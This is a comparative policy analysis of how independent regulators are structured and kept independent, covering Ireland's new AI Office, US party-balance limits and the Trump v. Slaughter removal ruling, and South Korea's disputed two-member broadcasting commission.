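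Ministers can designate authorities by regulation without going back to parliament, and Mondaq understood that the government intended to do this for the Office. Regulations that took effect on 31 July added market surveillance authorities, but the department's notice of the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes them only as "further bodies".

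A designation would in any case solve the compliance problem but give the Office little to do. The inspection powers in the Irish Act mostly concern a "relevant AI product", defined as one within the authority's own designated area. An authority without a designated area has no such products for its inspectors to examine.

### The board

The minister for enterprise appoints all seven members of the Irish Office's board, a chair and six ordinary members. Normally the minister must choose from people whom the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body, has recommended after a selection process. This limits the minister's choice somewhat, although the minister also agrees the selection criteria with the service. The Irish Act made an exception for the first board, whose members will set the Office's habits, and let the minister pick them directly.

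The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) gives the board members' backgrounds. Mary Doyle, the chair, held senior civil service posts in three departments, including the prime minister's. The other members are a professor of law, an emeritus professor of computing, an accountant who sits on the board of the state's enterprise agency, an AI executive at the image company Shutterstock, an AI executive at a company that serves investment funds, and a serving official of the Department of Enterprise.

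The Act mentions only the "desirability" of members with experience relevant to the Office's work, and reserves no seats for any of these backgrounds. The resulting board has a reasonable mix of law, technology, finance and administration. Nobody on it comes from a union or a civil rights group, though Doyle is also on the board of a body that represents charities. The Act bars politicians and the Office's own staff from membership, but not company employees or civil servants. A member with a material interest in a matter must disclose it and leave the room. That rule should work well enough when the board discusses a single company, but it is less useful against the ordinary sympathy that an industry executive has for industry or a departmental official has for the department.

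The sex-balance rule is weak. The minister must "in so far as is practicable, endeavour to ensure" an equitable balance between men and women. Five of the seven first members are women. A strict limit of two-thirds for either sex, like the principle in Kenya's constitution, would have required the minister to replace one of the women with a man.

The minister can remove a board member only on stated grounds, but one of these is that removal is "necessary for the effective and efficient performance" of the board's oversight. A minister who found a member obstructive could probably make that case. The member has some protection, because they must receive the reasons and have at least 30 working days to respond, and the minister must consider the board's views. The chief executive is better protected, because the board, not the minister, decides on removal, and parliament receives a statement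 of the reasons, which it does not when the minister removes a board member.

Reappointment gives the minister a gentler form of influence. Terms last up to five years, and members can serve up to eight years in total. A second term doesn't require another selection process, so a member who wants one needs only the minister's approval.

The board's quorum is five. To avoid replacing everybody at once, the Act gives three of the first members terms of up to three years and the other four terms of up to four years. If the three shorter terms end together and the minister is slow to fill the seats, only four members will remain and the board will be unable to meet. The minister must fill a seat "as soon as practicable" when a member resigns or dies, but the Act sets no deadline for filling a seat when a term runs out.

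### Directions from the minister

A ministerial direction is an instruction that a regulator must follow. Many systems of independent regulation allow directions on general policy but not on individual cases. However, a policy can be specific enough to decide a case, which is also the difficulty with the British proposal to let ministers set risk thresholds.

Section 11 of the Irish Act lets the minister direct the Office in writing to comply with government policies on AI, and the Office must obey. The minister has to lay a copy before both houses of parliament, which makes the direction public. Parliament has no stated power to cancel a direction, but if the minister gives the Office a new function by order, either house can annul that order within 21 sitting days.

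The minister may not issue directions to the Office about fines, the coordination of the other authorities, their joint investigations or their access to expertise. These exclusions cover most of what would matter in a dispute with a company. The minister can direct how the Office promotes innovation, informs the public and carries out any function that a minister adds later.

The exclusions do not cover the Office's national register of serious incidents and banned AI practices, or its first assessment of the complaints it receives. A minister could not order the Office to leave an incident out of the register, because the Act requires it to include "all" of them, but could perhaps influence how prominently the Office publicised a bad one. If the Office becomes a market surveillance authority, the exclusions would not cover its inspections either, since they apply to the part of the Act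 on fines and not the part on inspections and notices. However, Article 70 would then protect the Office under EU law, and a direction that interfered with an inspection would probably be unlawful.

The Act declares the Office independent "subject to this Act", but its other provisions give ministers several ways to influence the Office without issuing a direction. The Office must have regard to the government's policies in all its work, including work that directions cannot cover. The minister decides each year how much money to advance to it, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure, and both ministers must agree to its staff numbers. The chief executive may not question the merits of government policy before a parliamentary committee. Civil servants face a similar rule, but it is odd for an office that exists partly to supply expertise on AI, because government policy is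 one of the things a committee would most want an expert to assess.

### Coordination without command

The Office cannot direct any other state body. Its statutory tasks are to coordinate the competent authorities, help them share information and "support" their joint investigations. It must also set up a forum where they can meet. Mondaq describes its leverage as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational". India's air quality commission, by contrast, can give orders to state governments.

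The Office can insist on little, as the handling of complaints shows. Anyone can complain to the Office about a breach of the AI Act. The Office makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint to the authority for the relevant sector, or to the EU's AI Office if it concerns a system built on a general-purpose model. The sectoral authority then makes its own assessment, and section 61 of the Irish Act allows it to "take no further action". If the Office thinks the Central Bank was wrong to drop a complaint about a lending system, it can raise the matter in the forum.

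The law requires the authorities to send the Office copies of their annual reports to the Commission and of the notifications they receive about serious incidents. They must also tell the Office when they let a high-risk system onto the market before the normal checks. The Office's closest equivalent to a power of instruction concerns sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can try out a new system. The minister may make regulations that let the Office issue "guidelines and procedures" to other authorities for running sandboxes.

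A coordinator of this kind can be useful because fifteen authorities could easily interpret the same rule in fifteen ways, and most of them would probably welcome a shared interpretation from somebody with more expertise. It is much less effective when two authorities both claim a case or neither wants it. They can sign an agreement that one will hold back while the other acts, but the Office cannot make them sign, and the Act gives nobody the job of breaking a deadlock.

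The sectoral authorities have the strong powers. Their officers can enter business premises, using reasonable force if necessary, but need the occupier's consent or a court warrant to enter a home. They can also copy records, demand passwords and buy products under a cover identity to test them. They can require any person to supply information, though not under oath. It is an offence to refuse without a reasonable excuse or to mislead them. A provider also commits an offence if it withholds requested documents or training data, or requested source code where the AI Act's conditions for access are met.

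They can also give orders. According to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework* (2026), an officer who reasonably suspects a breach can issue a contravention notice. Prohibition notices are for banned practices and for systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies, so these notices could presumably go to a ministry, though in some fields the authority that would have to send them is a minister.

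### What Ireland left for later

Fines require more steps than notices. An authority that wants to impose a fine refers the case to an independent adjudicator, and the High Court must confirm the adjudicator's decision before it takes effect. The minister appoints the adjudicators but may not give directions about their work.

Some authorities may not be able to use this route yet. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Act into operation on 31 July, except for two paragraphs of the definition that determines which authorities the chapters on fines apply to. This appears to exclude two categories of authority for now, but their officers can still inspect and issue notices.

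The government also dropped several items from the February outline. The department had planned provisions on commitments and settlements, which let a regulator close a case when a company promises to change or admits a breach. The Act has no sections under those headings. This may slow enforcement, because small authorities usually rely on settlements to avoid long proceedings.

The bill also omits the outline's levy to fund the competent authorities' work under the Act, so the authorities will have to pay for AI specialists from budgets funded by ministers or existing levies. The minister said to expect a second bill in autumn 2026 to deal with the Digital Omnibus's changes to the AI Act.

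## Party limits on United States commissions

Ireland's minister appoints every member of the AI Office's board, and Irish law does not try to balance their political views. The United States has tried to balance political views on federal commissions since the early 1880s by limiting how many members may belong to one party. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) reports that dozens of commissions have such a limit.

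The FTC has five seats, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six. Both allow at most three members from one party. The FTC decides by a majority of the commissioners taking part, but the FEC needs four votes even when some of its seats are empty, so a minority of its sitting members can then block a decision.

### Blocking and dissenting

On a full FTC, the president's party normally has three seats and the other party two. If the three vote together, they win. The two can publish a dissent, which may help a company that appeals or alert Congress to a problem. They can block a decision only if one of the three changes sides or sits out, which leaves a two-two tie.

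The Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a fine or write a rule. When it is full, with three members from each party, neither party can reach four without at least one vote from the other. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the four.

A party cannot act alone if a decision requires more votes than the number of seats one party may hold. The FEC requires four votes and limits each party to three seats. The FTC has the same seat limit but requires only three votes, so minority members can take part in decisions but cannot block them. Congress could give the minority a veto at the FTC by requiring four votes, without changing the allocation of seats.

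Vacancies make each remaining FEC member more powerful, up to the point where the whole body stops:

| FEC members in office | Members who can block a decision together |
|---|---|
| Six | Three |
| Five | Two |
| Four | Any one |
| Three or fewer | The commission cannot act at all |

Vacancies at the FTC can leave one party in control. In January 2025 the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary after a change of president. That left two members from each party, and for a few weeks each party could block the other. President Trump then fired the two remaining Democrats, which allowed the two Republicans to act without them. The Senate soon confirmed a third Republican, as Engadget's *Trump now has full control of the FTC* reported. By June 2026 the commission was back to two members.

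None of this broke the party limit, which only caps the number of commissioners from one party. Once three Republicans are seated, the other two seats can go only to Democrats, independents or members of smaller parties. A president who wants none of these loses nothing at the FTC by leaving the seats empty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the White House press secretary answered "No" when asked in March 2025 whether Trump would appoint Democrats to such commissions.

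The usual three-two split between the parties is a custom. Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* notes that the law does not require the president to choose a Democrat for a vacant seat on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Senators have also often confirmed nominees in pairs, one from each party. In November 2026 a Senate committee approved a third Republican for the Federal Communications Commission without pairing her with a Democrat, and the committee's Democrats boycotted the meeting. The law does not require the president to nominate in pairs, as Ted Cruz, the chairman, said in reply, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*.

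Whether a body of twenty split ten and ten, like the one in the 2023 National AI Commission Act, is safer for the minority depends on its voting rule. If a decision needs a majority of all twenty seats, neither party can reach the required eleven votes alone, even when some seats are empty. If it needs only a majority of the members in office, a single vacancy lets the other party act alone, because ten of nineteen is a majority. If only the members present are counted, one absence has the same effect. A quorum of eleven lets either party prevent a meeting by staying away, while a quorum of ten lets one party meet without the other.

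A larger body does have a better chance of including someone who will cross party lines. Suppose each opposition member independently has a one-in-ten chance of supporting a given proposal. The chance that at least one will support it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, with three opposition members, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, with ten. Members of the same party tend to vote together, so the real difference would be smaller.

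### Do opposition seats go to real opponents?

Many scholars suspected that party limits were pointless, because a president could pick conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans for the other party's seats. Feinstein and Hemel tested this across a range of commissions by comparing appointees' political leanings, which they estimated from campaign donations.

They found that members from the other party have increasingly shared the views of their own party rather than those of the president who appointed them. Their main explanation, "partisan sort", is that ideology and party have become more closely linked. A president in the 1960s could find plenty of conservative Democrats, but there are few left to appoint. Another likely reason is that Senate leaders of the opposition party customarily propose candidates for its seats.

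So party limits had more effect in a polarised country than their critics expected, at least while presidents filled the seats. The study offers less evidence on whether balanced commissions make better decisions. Donations also reflect a person's general politics, which may not predict their view of a technical question. If the parties have no settled positions on a subject, a Democrat and a Republican might agree about everything that matters, and a party limit would then not secure a range of opinion.

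Strong partisans are likely to deadlock in a body that needs cross-party votes. Ann Ravel, a Democratic member of the FEC until 2017, calculated that ties rose from about 3 percent of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 to 30 percent in those closed in 2016. Ravel strongly criticized her Republican colleagues, and one difficult case can produce several tied votes, but the increase is too large for these factors to explain much of it.

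Former commissioners disagree about the cause. Caroline Hunter, a Republican, blamed the even split. Weintraub, a Democrat, and Trevor Potter, a Republican, blamed some Republican members' lack of interest in enforcing the law, according to The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*. The even split cannot be the whole explanation, because the four-vote rule was the same in 2006 and 2016. The members' attitudes must have changed, and their disagreement then led to inaction because of the rule.

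### The election commission without a quorum

A deadlocked FEC could still do a lot of routine work. In the year before May 2025, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, an average of less than $6,000 per case, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). This work stopped when the FEC then lost its quorum.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lost its quorum in 2025 after three members left. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January, Trump fired Ellen Weintraub in February, and Allen Dickerson, another Republican, left at the end of April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum*. That left three members, one short of the four needed for a quorum. If Weintraub had stayed, the commission could have continued until October, when a fourth member left.

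Weintraub was the first FEC commissioner from the opposition party to be fired by a president, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. She had served for 23 years, the last 18 after her term expired, because members can stay until they are replaced. She called her removal illegal but did not challenge it in court. FEC commissioners have never had statutory protection from removal, so their job security had depended on presidents choosing not to fire them.

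When the FEC has fewer than four members, its staff can still publish campaigns' financial reports, answer basic questions and receive complaints, but the commission cannot open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal advice. CBS News found that the number of pending enforcement cases had risen from 154 to 307 in a year. By December 2026 nearly a third of them were approaching the five-year limit for legal action. If the vacancies last long enough, some of the accused will escape legal action because the limit has passed.

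The lack of a quorum has affected politicians of both parties. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked whether she could use campaign funds to pay for childcare while she voted, and an official told her that the commission could not issue an opinion. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat asked for help in stopping AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections. Shana Broussard, one of the two remaining commissioners, replied that the agency could not proceed. She had to sign as an individual because she could not speak for the agency without a quorum.

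Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs a group that advocates stricter enforcement, told CBS News that campaigns were pushing the boundaries more than usual. He also said the agency had rarely acted quickly on complaints even with a full commission, so the vacancy may have changed campaigns' expectations more than their risk of a fine.

Some enforcement has moved to the courts, where people who complained to the FEC can sue it for failing to act. When a Democratic fundraising group brought such a case, the commission responded with a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Lee Goodman, a former Republican chair, told NOTUS that the extra lawsuits are the worst consequence of the vacancy. He also suspects that Republicans suffer more from it, because watchdog groups complain about them more often. Nobody can check this, since the FEC does not publish the complaints it receives. But private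 litigants choose their own targets, so a party that leaves a regulator's seats empty may not benefit.

In December 2020 the Senate ended an earlier lapse in the FEC's quorum by confirming three commissioners at once, as Garrett (2023) records in *Federal Election Commission*. The current lapse is the longest in the agency's history, according to the FEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

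It may be about to end. Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. Democratic senators objected in a March letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026) that he had passed over the Democratic candidate their leader had proposed months earlier. On 1 December a Senate committee sent both nominees to the full Senate on a party-line vote, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). Republicans hold 53 seats and will probably confirm them before Democrats take over the Senate early next year. Former Republican commissioners warned in a letter that Democrats could then block the nominees "indefinitely", according to Greenwood's *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (2026).

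Confirming the nominees would give the FEC two Republicans and two Democrats, so it could act only when all four agreed. One resignation or firing would shut it down again, as IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms?* points out. The four commissioners would also start with more than 300 cases and a depleted staff.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Unlike Weintraub, members of many other commissions were legally protected from removal by the president except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the usual American wording of a for-cause rule. Two old cases supported different answers to whether Congress could impose such a rule. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. It described removal as part of the executive power that the Constitution gives the president.

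*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, without giving a legal cause. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor, reasoning that the FTC worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court and exercised none of the president's power. Congress took this as permission to create many more commissions whose members were protected from removal without cause.

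Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the FTC in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. Both sued. Bedoya later resigned, but Slaughter won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The US Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion starts from the clause that gives "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasons that a president needs officials to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can dismiss them. He also cites the first Congress, which set up departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could remove their heads.

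Under about 80 statutes, the FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court. Roberts reasons that these are all executive powers, so the president must be able to fire the people who hold them. He concludes that the FTC hardly fit the 1935 decision's description of it even then. The Court overruled nearly all of that decision, leaving only the observation that a body with "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the president's control.

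Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which two other justices joined, argues that the Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment. It says Congress and more than a dozen presidents therefore settled the matter themselves, starting with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. She also argues that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935, so its growth since then is no reason to abandon the 1935 precedent.

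Sotomayor also warns that party limits lose their effect without protection from removal, because a president can fire every member from the other party. Enough firings could leave a commission with only its chair. The FTC had already lost both its Democrats, so this is the most practical part of the dissent for anyone designing a new regulator.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress may have given commissions wide powers to make rules and judge cases because it believed that no president would control them. Now the president effectively holds those powers, and Congress would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to take them back over a veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. If other justices follow him, an AI regulator with a broad mandate to write safety rules could face a challenge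 to that mandate as well as to its members' job security.

On the same day, however, the Court upheld the for-cause protection of Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Court held that he had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. It did not settle what would count as good cause, so a president could try again with better procedure.

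The majority justified the exception on historical grounds: the early national banks influenced monetary policy without full presidential control, and the Federal Reserve follows in their tradition. Sotomayor asked why the danger of political interference should matter for monetary policy but not for nuclear safety or dangerous products. Apart from the history, the majority does not answer this very well. An AI regulator could not easily use the exception, since it has no eighteenth-century predecessor.

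### What Congress can still do

The ruling struck down the FTC's removal protection but left its party limit in place. Cooley treats who may be fired and who may be appointed as separate questions, though it notes that some lawyers think party limits are vulnerable too. A writer for the Yale Journal on Regulation expects challenges to party limits, professional qualifications and quorum rules. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told The Washington Times in 2025 that the administration was attacking only the limits on firing.

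A party limit alone now gives opposition members a seat only for as long as the president tolerates them. They can still read internal papers, question staff and publish dissents, which has some value for Congress and the public. But a president has most reason to fire the members whose dissents do real damage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could add quorum and supermajority rules. A commission with a bare majority from the president's party would then need at least one other vote to act. In a five-member AI regulator with at most three members from one party, a four-vote rule would prevent those three from acting alone, as at the FEC. The president could fire both opposition members, but the remaining three could not decide anything.

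This protects opposition members only from a president who wants the regulator to work. A president who would prefer an idle regulator can get one by firing them. An idle regulator suits AI companies well unless they need a licence to release a model. In that case, it holds up every new model, and the companies will lobby for nominations.

Another option is a body that only investigates. Roberts cites *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue lawbreakers from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may merely help Congress legislate. Five justices joined this part of the opinion, but Clarence Thomas did not. However, the opinion also counts investigating businesses for compliance with the law among the FTC's executive functions. A commission that studies AI accidents and reports to Congress would therefore be legally safer than one that examines whether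 a particular company has broken a rule.

Even a weak mandate may not protect members from being fired in practice. Days after the ruling, the White House fired the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that mainly advises states on running elections. Its last Republican resigned, leaving it with no members. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that a White House official cited the *Slaughter* decision as authority for the firings. The commission also certifies voting equipment, so the firings do not clearly test the exception. But members of any future investigative body might have to go to court to find out whether the exception covers them, and their seats could be empty in the meantime.

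An independent commission would probably be safest legally as part of Congress. Roberts writes that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, already works this way, and the president cannot fire its head. Congressional leaders could choose the commission's members directly and give each party seats, and a president could not leave those seats empty or remove their occupants.

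Congressional leaders originally chose four of the FEC's six voting members, but *Buckley* held that people chosen in this way could not enforce the law. A congressional AI commission could hold hearings, publish findings and perhaps use subpoenas, but someone in the executive branch would have to act on what it found. It would also depend on Congress's continued interest. In 1995 Congress ended funding for its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on scientific questions, and the office closed.

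The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials, including expert staff, or whether civil service protections will survive. A regulator's technical judgement may depend more on the staff who test the models than on its commissioners, so these questions could matter as much as what happens to the board.

### Which kind of regulator is more accountable?

Roberts argues that spreading power also spreads responsibility. If a commission makes a bad decision and the president cannot change its members, voters do not know whom to punish. He adds that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress, which controls its budget. Caruso (2026) makes the complaint more strongly in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, describing officials who made policy for millions of people with no meaningful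 check on their power.

This exaggerates how free the commissioners were. As Sotomayor notes, the president already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could fire a member for neglect or misconduct. The agency's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. Courts could also overturn its decisions. Slaughter told NPR (2026) that independence lets commissioners decide on the facts and in the public's interest.

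Elections work best as a check on large, visible choices, such as whether to regulate frontier AI at all, and are much weaker for individual cases. A voter judges everything a president does with one vote every four years, and is unlikely to base that vote on whether the regulator was lenient with one company. A president in a second term does not face the voters again. Published reasons and court review would probably do more to hold a regulator accountable for decisions about particular models.

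Mark Christie, a former chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told E&E News he fears that companies will now lobby the White House for the result they want (*Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence*). Laura Swett, the current chair, replied that the restrictions on private contacts about pending cases still apply, because they come from the legal right to a fair process, not from the commissioners' job security. Ari Peskoe, an energy law scholar, can imagine a president arguing that those restrictions cannot constitutionally apply to the White House, though he does not predict how a court would rule.

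## Appointment shares in South Korea's broadcasting regulator

South Korea used appointment shares for its broadcasting regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), dividing the choice of members between the president and the National Assembly. A party limit, by contrast, leaves the choice of every member to the president. The KCC began work in 2008 with five full-time members. The president chose two, including the chair. The National Assembly recommended the other three, one on behalf of the president's party and two on behalf of the other parties, and the president formally appointed them. A full commission therefore had three members from the government's side and two from the opposition's.

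The commission was an agency under the president, but its founding law exempted much of its regulatory work from the prime minister's usual power to direct agencies, according to the English text on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Members also needed relevant experience, such as 15 years at a broadcasting, press or communications organisation.

The seats mattered because the KCC helped decide who ran the public broadcasters. It recommended the directors of KBS, the largest of them. It also appointed the nine directors of the foundation that is the main shareholder of another broadcaster, MBC, and those directors can appoint and dismiss MBC's president (Money Today, 2026). An August 2024 editorial, *Politicians must clear the public broadcast mess*, complained that every new governing party had tried to install friendly executives.

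### How five members became two

To fill one of the Assembly's seats, a party had to nominate a candidate, the Assembly had to vote for them and the president had to appoint them. In March 2023 the Assembly, where the opposition Democratic Party had a majority, recommended Choi Min-hee, a former Democratic legislator. President Yoon Suk Yeol did not appoint her. The government questioned whether her previous post at an industry association disqualified her, because the law barred people with recent ties to the industry in order to prevent regulatory capture. Because of this dispute, the opposition seat was still empty when Choi withdrew about seven months later.

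The Democrats also obstructed appointments. In August 2023 the president's party proposed Lee Jin-sook, a former MBC executive, for its seat, but the Assembly never voted on her nomination. The terms of the remaining Assembly nominees ended that month, leaving only the president's two appointees.

The people in those two seats kept changing. The Assembly can impeach officials, who are then suspended until the Constitutional Court rules. Two chairs, Lee Dong-kwan in December 2023 and Kim Hong-il in July 2024, resigned before the Assembly could vote to impeach them, so that Yoon could replace them immediately. On 31 July 2024, Yoon gave one of his seats to Lee Jin-sook, whom the Assembly had declined to consider, and made her chair. He gave the other to Kim Tae-kyu. The two met that day and chose seven directors for KBS and six for MBC's foundation. The Assembly impeached Lee Jin-sook two days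 later.

### Can two members decide?

The law required the votes of a majority of the "members in office" but did not clearly state how many had to attend. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *법원 “신동호 EBS 사장 임명 처분 취소해야”···‘이진숙 2인 방통위’ 또 졌다* reports that the KCC argued that two members out of two were a majority. The law for the US Federal Election Commission sets the number at four, so it was clear that the commission could no longer act when it fell to three members.

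The Korean courts mostly ruled against the two-member KCC, but not always:

| Decision by two members | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| Six directors for MBC's foundation | Suspended the appointments in August 2024 |
| Fine on MBC's programme *PD Notebook* | Annulled it in October 2024 |
| Approval of a new largest shareholder for the news channel YTN | Annulled it in November 2025; appeal ruling due on 18 December 2026 |
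| Seven directors for KBS | Annulled their appointments in January 2026 |
| New president of the educational broadcaster EBS | Suspended the appointment in April 2025 and annulled it in March 2026 |
| New auditor of KBS | Suspended the appointment in June 2025 but upheld it in May 2026 |

The Seoul Administrative Court cancelled a fine of only 15 million won (about $11,000) against *PD Notebook* because two votes did not meet the quorum, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Cancels Fine Against MBC PD Notebook... "Broadcasting Commission's Two-Person Decision Illegal"*. The KCC announced an appeal the next day. The case showed that the problem reached beyond appointments, because a company that the regulator had punished could now escape the penalty without arguing about whether it had broken a rule.

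The same court explained its reasoning more fully when it annulled the appointment of the EBS president. SBS's *법원 "'2인 방통위' 의결은 위법…EBS 신임 사장 임명 취소"* reports that the court held that at least three members must be in office, because that is the minimum for a body that decides by majority. Two members can only agree or tie, so neither can outvote the other.

However, this test does not guarantee that more than one political side is represented. The president's two appointees and one nominee from his own party would have met the three-member requirement without any opposition member. Even if the third member had come from the opposition, the president's two appointees could have won every vote, including those on the KBS and EBS appointments.

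The YTN judgment came closer to addressing the political sources of appointments. OhmyNews' *YTN 민영화의 절차적 하자, '헌법적 가치'로 치유해야*, a commentary in favour of cancelling the approval, reports that the court held that the commission's decisions require checks and balances, political pluralism and deliberation. This is a reason to include opposition members. But the courts annulled the decisions because there were too few members, and did not require a member from each appointing source.

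Another division of the Seoul Administrative Court reached the opposite conclusion in May 2026 and upheld the appointment of a KBS auditor. The judges read "members in office" to mean the people in post at the time of the vote, Yoon Jun-sik reports in *법원 “방통위 ‘2인 체제’ KBS 감사 임명 의결 적법”*. They thought the legislature had chosen these words so that the commission could keep working when some seats were empty.

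This is the more natural reading of the words, and it stops the Assembly from shutting down a regulator by withholding nominees. But it also gives a president a reason to refuse to appoint those nominees, because he controls every vote while their seats are empty. The three-member rule removes that incentive but gives the Assembly a reason to withhold nominees, because a boycott becomes more effective.

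South Korea's highest courts have not settled whether two members are enough for the regulator to make decisions. In January 2025 the Constitutional Court split 4–4 on whether to remove Lee Jin-sook, with four justices accepting two-member decisions and four requiring at least three members. Removal takes six votes, so she returned to work. The court was itself one justice short because of a dispute over another of the Assembly's nominees. Democratic legislators said the result was not a pardon for the two-member system, Asia Business Daily reported. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the suspension of the KBS auditor's appointment stand, but without a full review and without deciding whether two members were enough.

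In January 2026 the Seoul High Court overturned the dismissal of Kwon Tae-sun, the chair of MBC's foundation, and the KCC's successor accepted the ruling. In July the successor also cancelled the appointment of the director who had replaced her. According to DigitalToday, the successor's chair said the court had found no grounds for the dismissal, so the case is weak evidence about the quorum, though news reports often count it among the defeats of the two-member KCC.

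The EBS court annulled the appointment but refused to declare it void from the start. The judges reasoned that the defect was not obvious enough to make the appointment void, because the law had no clear attendance rule and there was no settled precedent. Unlike a void decision, which never has legal effect, a decision that can only be annulled remains in force until a court strikes it down. The two-member decisions that nobody took to court therefore presumably still stand. A challenger also needs a direct legal interest. In the YTN case, the employee shareholders won but the court dismissed the union's suit for lack of standing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Orders Korea Communications Commission to Revoke Approval of YTN Largest Shareholder Change*.

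### The seven-member replacement

After Yoon lost office in April 2025, the Democrats won the presidency and could decide what happened to the commission. On 1 October 2025 a new law abolished the KCC and created the Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC). The law kept the staff but ended the job of Lee Jin-sook, the only member left, without anyone having to prove misconduct. For-cause removal rules offer members little protection from a legislature that can abolish their regulator and create a similar one.

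The KMCC has seven members, three full-time and four part-time. The president chooses two, the president's party recommends two and the opposition recommends three. At least four members must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides.

This repairs the defect that led to the lawsuits. Two presidential appointees can no longer make decisions on their own, and no court ruling is needed to establish that. But the new law did not prevent empty seats, and the KMCC could not hold a valid meeting for its first six months. President Lee Jae-myung had filled only his own two seats before he appointed four more members on 31 March 2026, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *방미통위, ‘YTN 최대주주 변경 승인 취소’ 논의 본격화…외부 법률자문단 구성*. One full-time seat, which belongs to the opposition People Power Party, was still vacant in mid-April. Reports of an August meeting list the same six members.

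At its first full meeting, on 10 April, the KMCC dealt with 23 delayed items, including the renewal of 150 stations' authorisations (DigitalToday, 2026). The delay was awkward but tolerable because broadcasters had kept operating in the meantime.

The KMCC's quorum still does not require members from more than one political side. The president's two appointees and the two from the president's party make four, so they can meet and decide without any opposition member. The old commission was supposed to work in roughly the same way when full, with the government's side in the majority. If the opposition boycotts the KMCC, it therefore loses its say in decisions but cannot block them, as long as all four other members attend. Requiring at least one member from each side to attend would prevent this, but it would also let either side stop the commission from meeting by staying away.

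### The YTN approval, two years later

In late 2023 the company Eugene ENT paid two state-owned companies 319.9 billion won (about $240 million) for their combined 30.95 percent stake in the channel YTN. The KCC's two members approved the change of largest shareholder in February 2024. YTN's union and employee shareholders had asked for both members to step aside because of conflicts of interest, but the two members dismissed the requests themselves. They did not seek outside legal advice, according to Asia Business Daily's *Two-Person KCC System, 'Self-Dismissal' of Recusal Requests Without External Legal Advice*. If either had stepped aside, the other could not have formed a majority.

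After the court annulled the approval in November 2025, the new commission dropped its appeal on the instructions of the Justice Ministry, according to ZDNet Korea's *YTN 최대주주 변경승인 취소?* (2026). An independent regulator is supposed to make such decisions itself, but the KMCC had no quorum at the time and could not have voted on an appeal. Eugene appealed alone. SBS's *'YTN 승인 취소' 항소심 12월 18일 선고…유진이엔티, 청문절차 연기 요청* reported that the Seoul High Court held its first hearing in August 2026 and set its ruling for 18 December.

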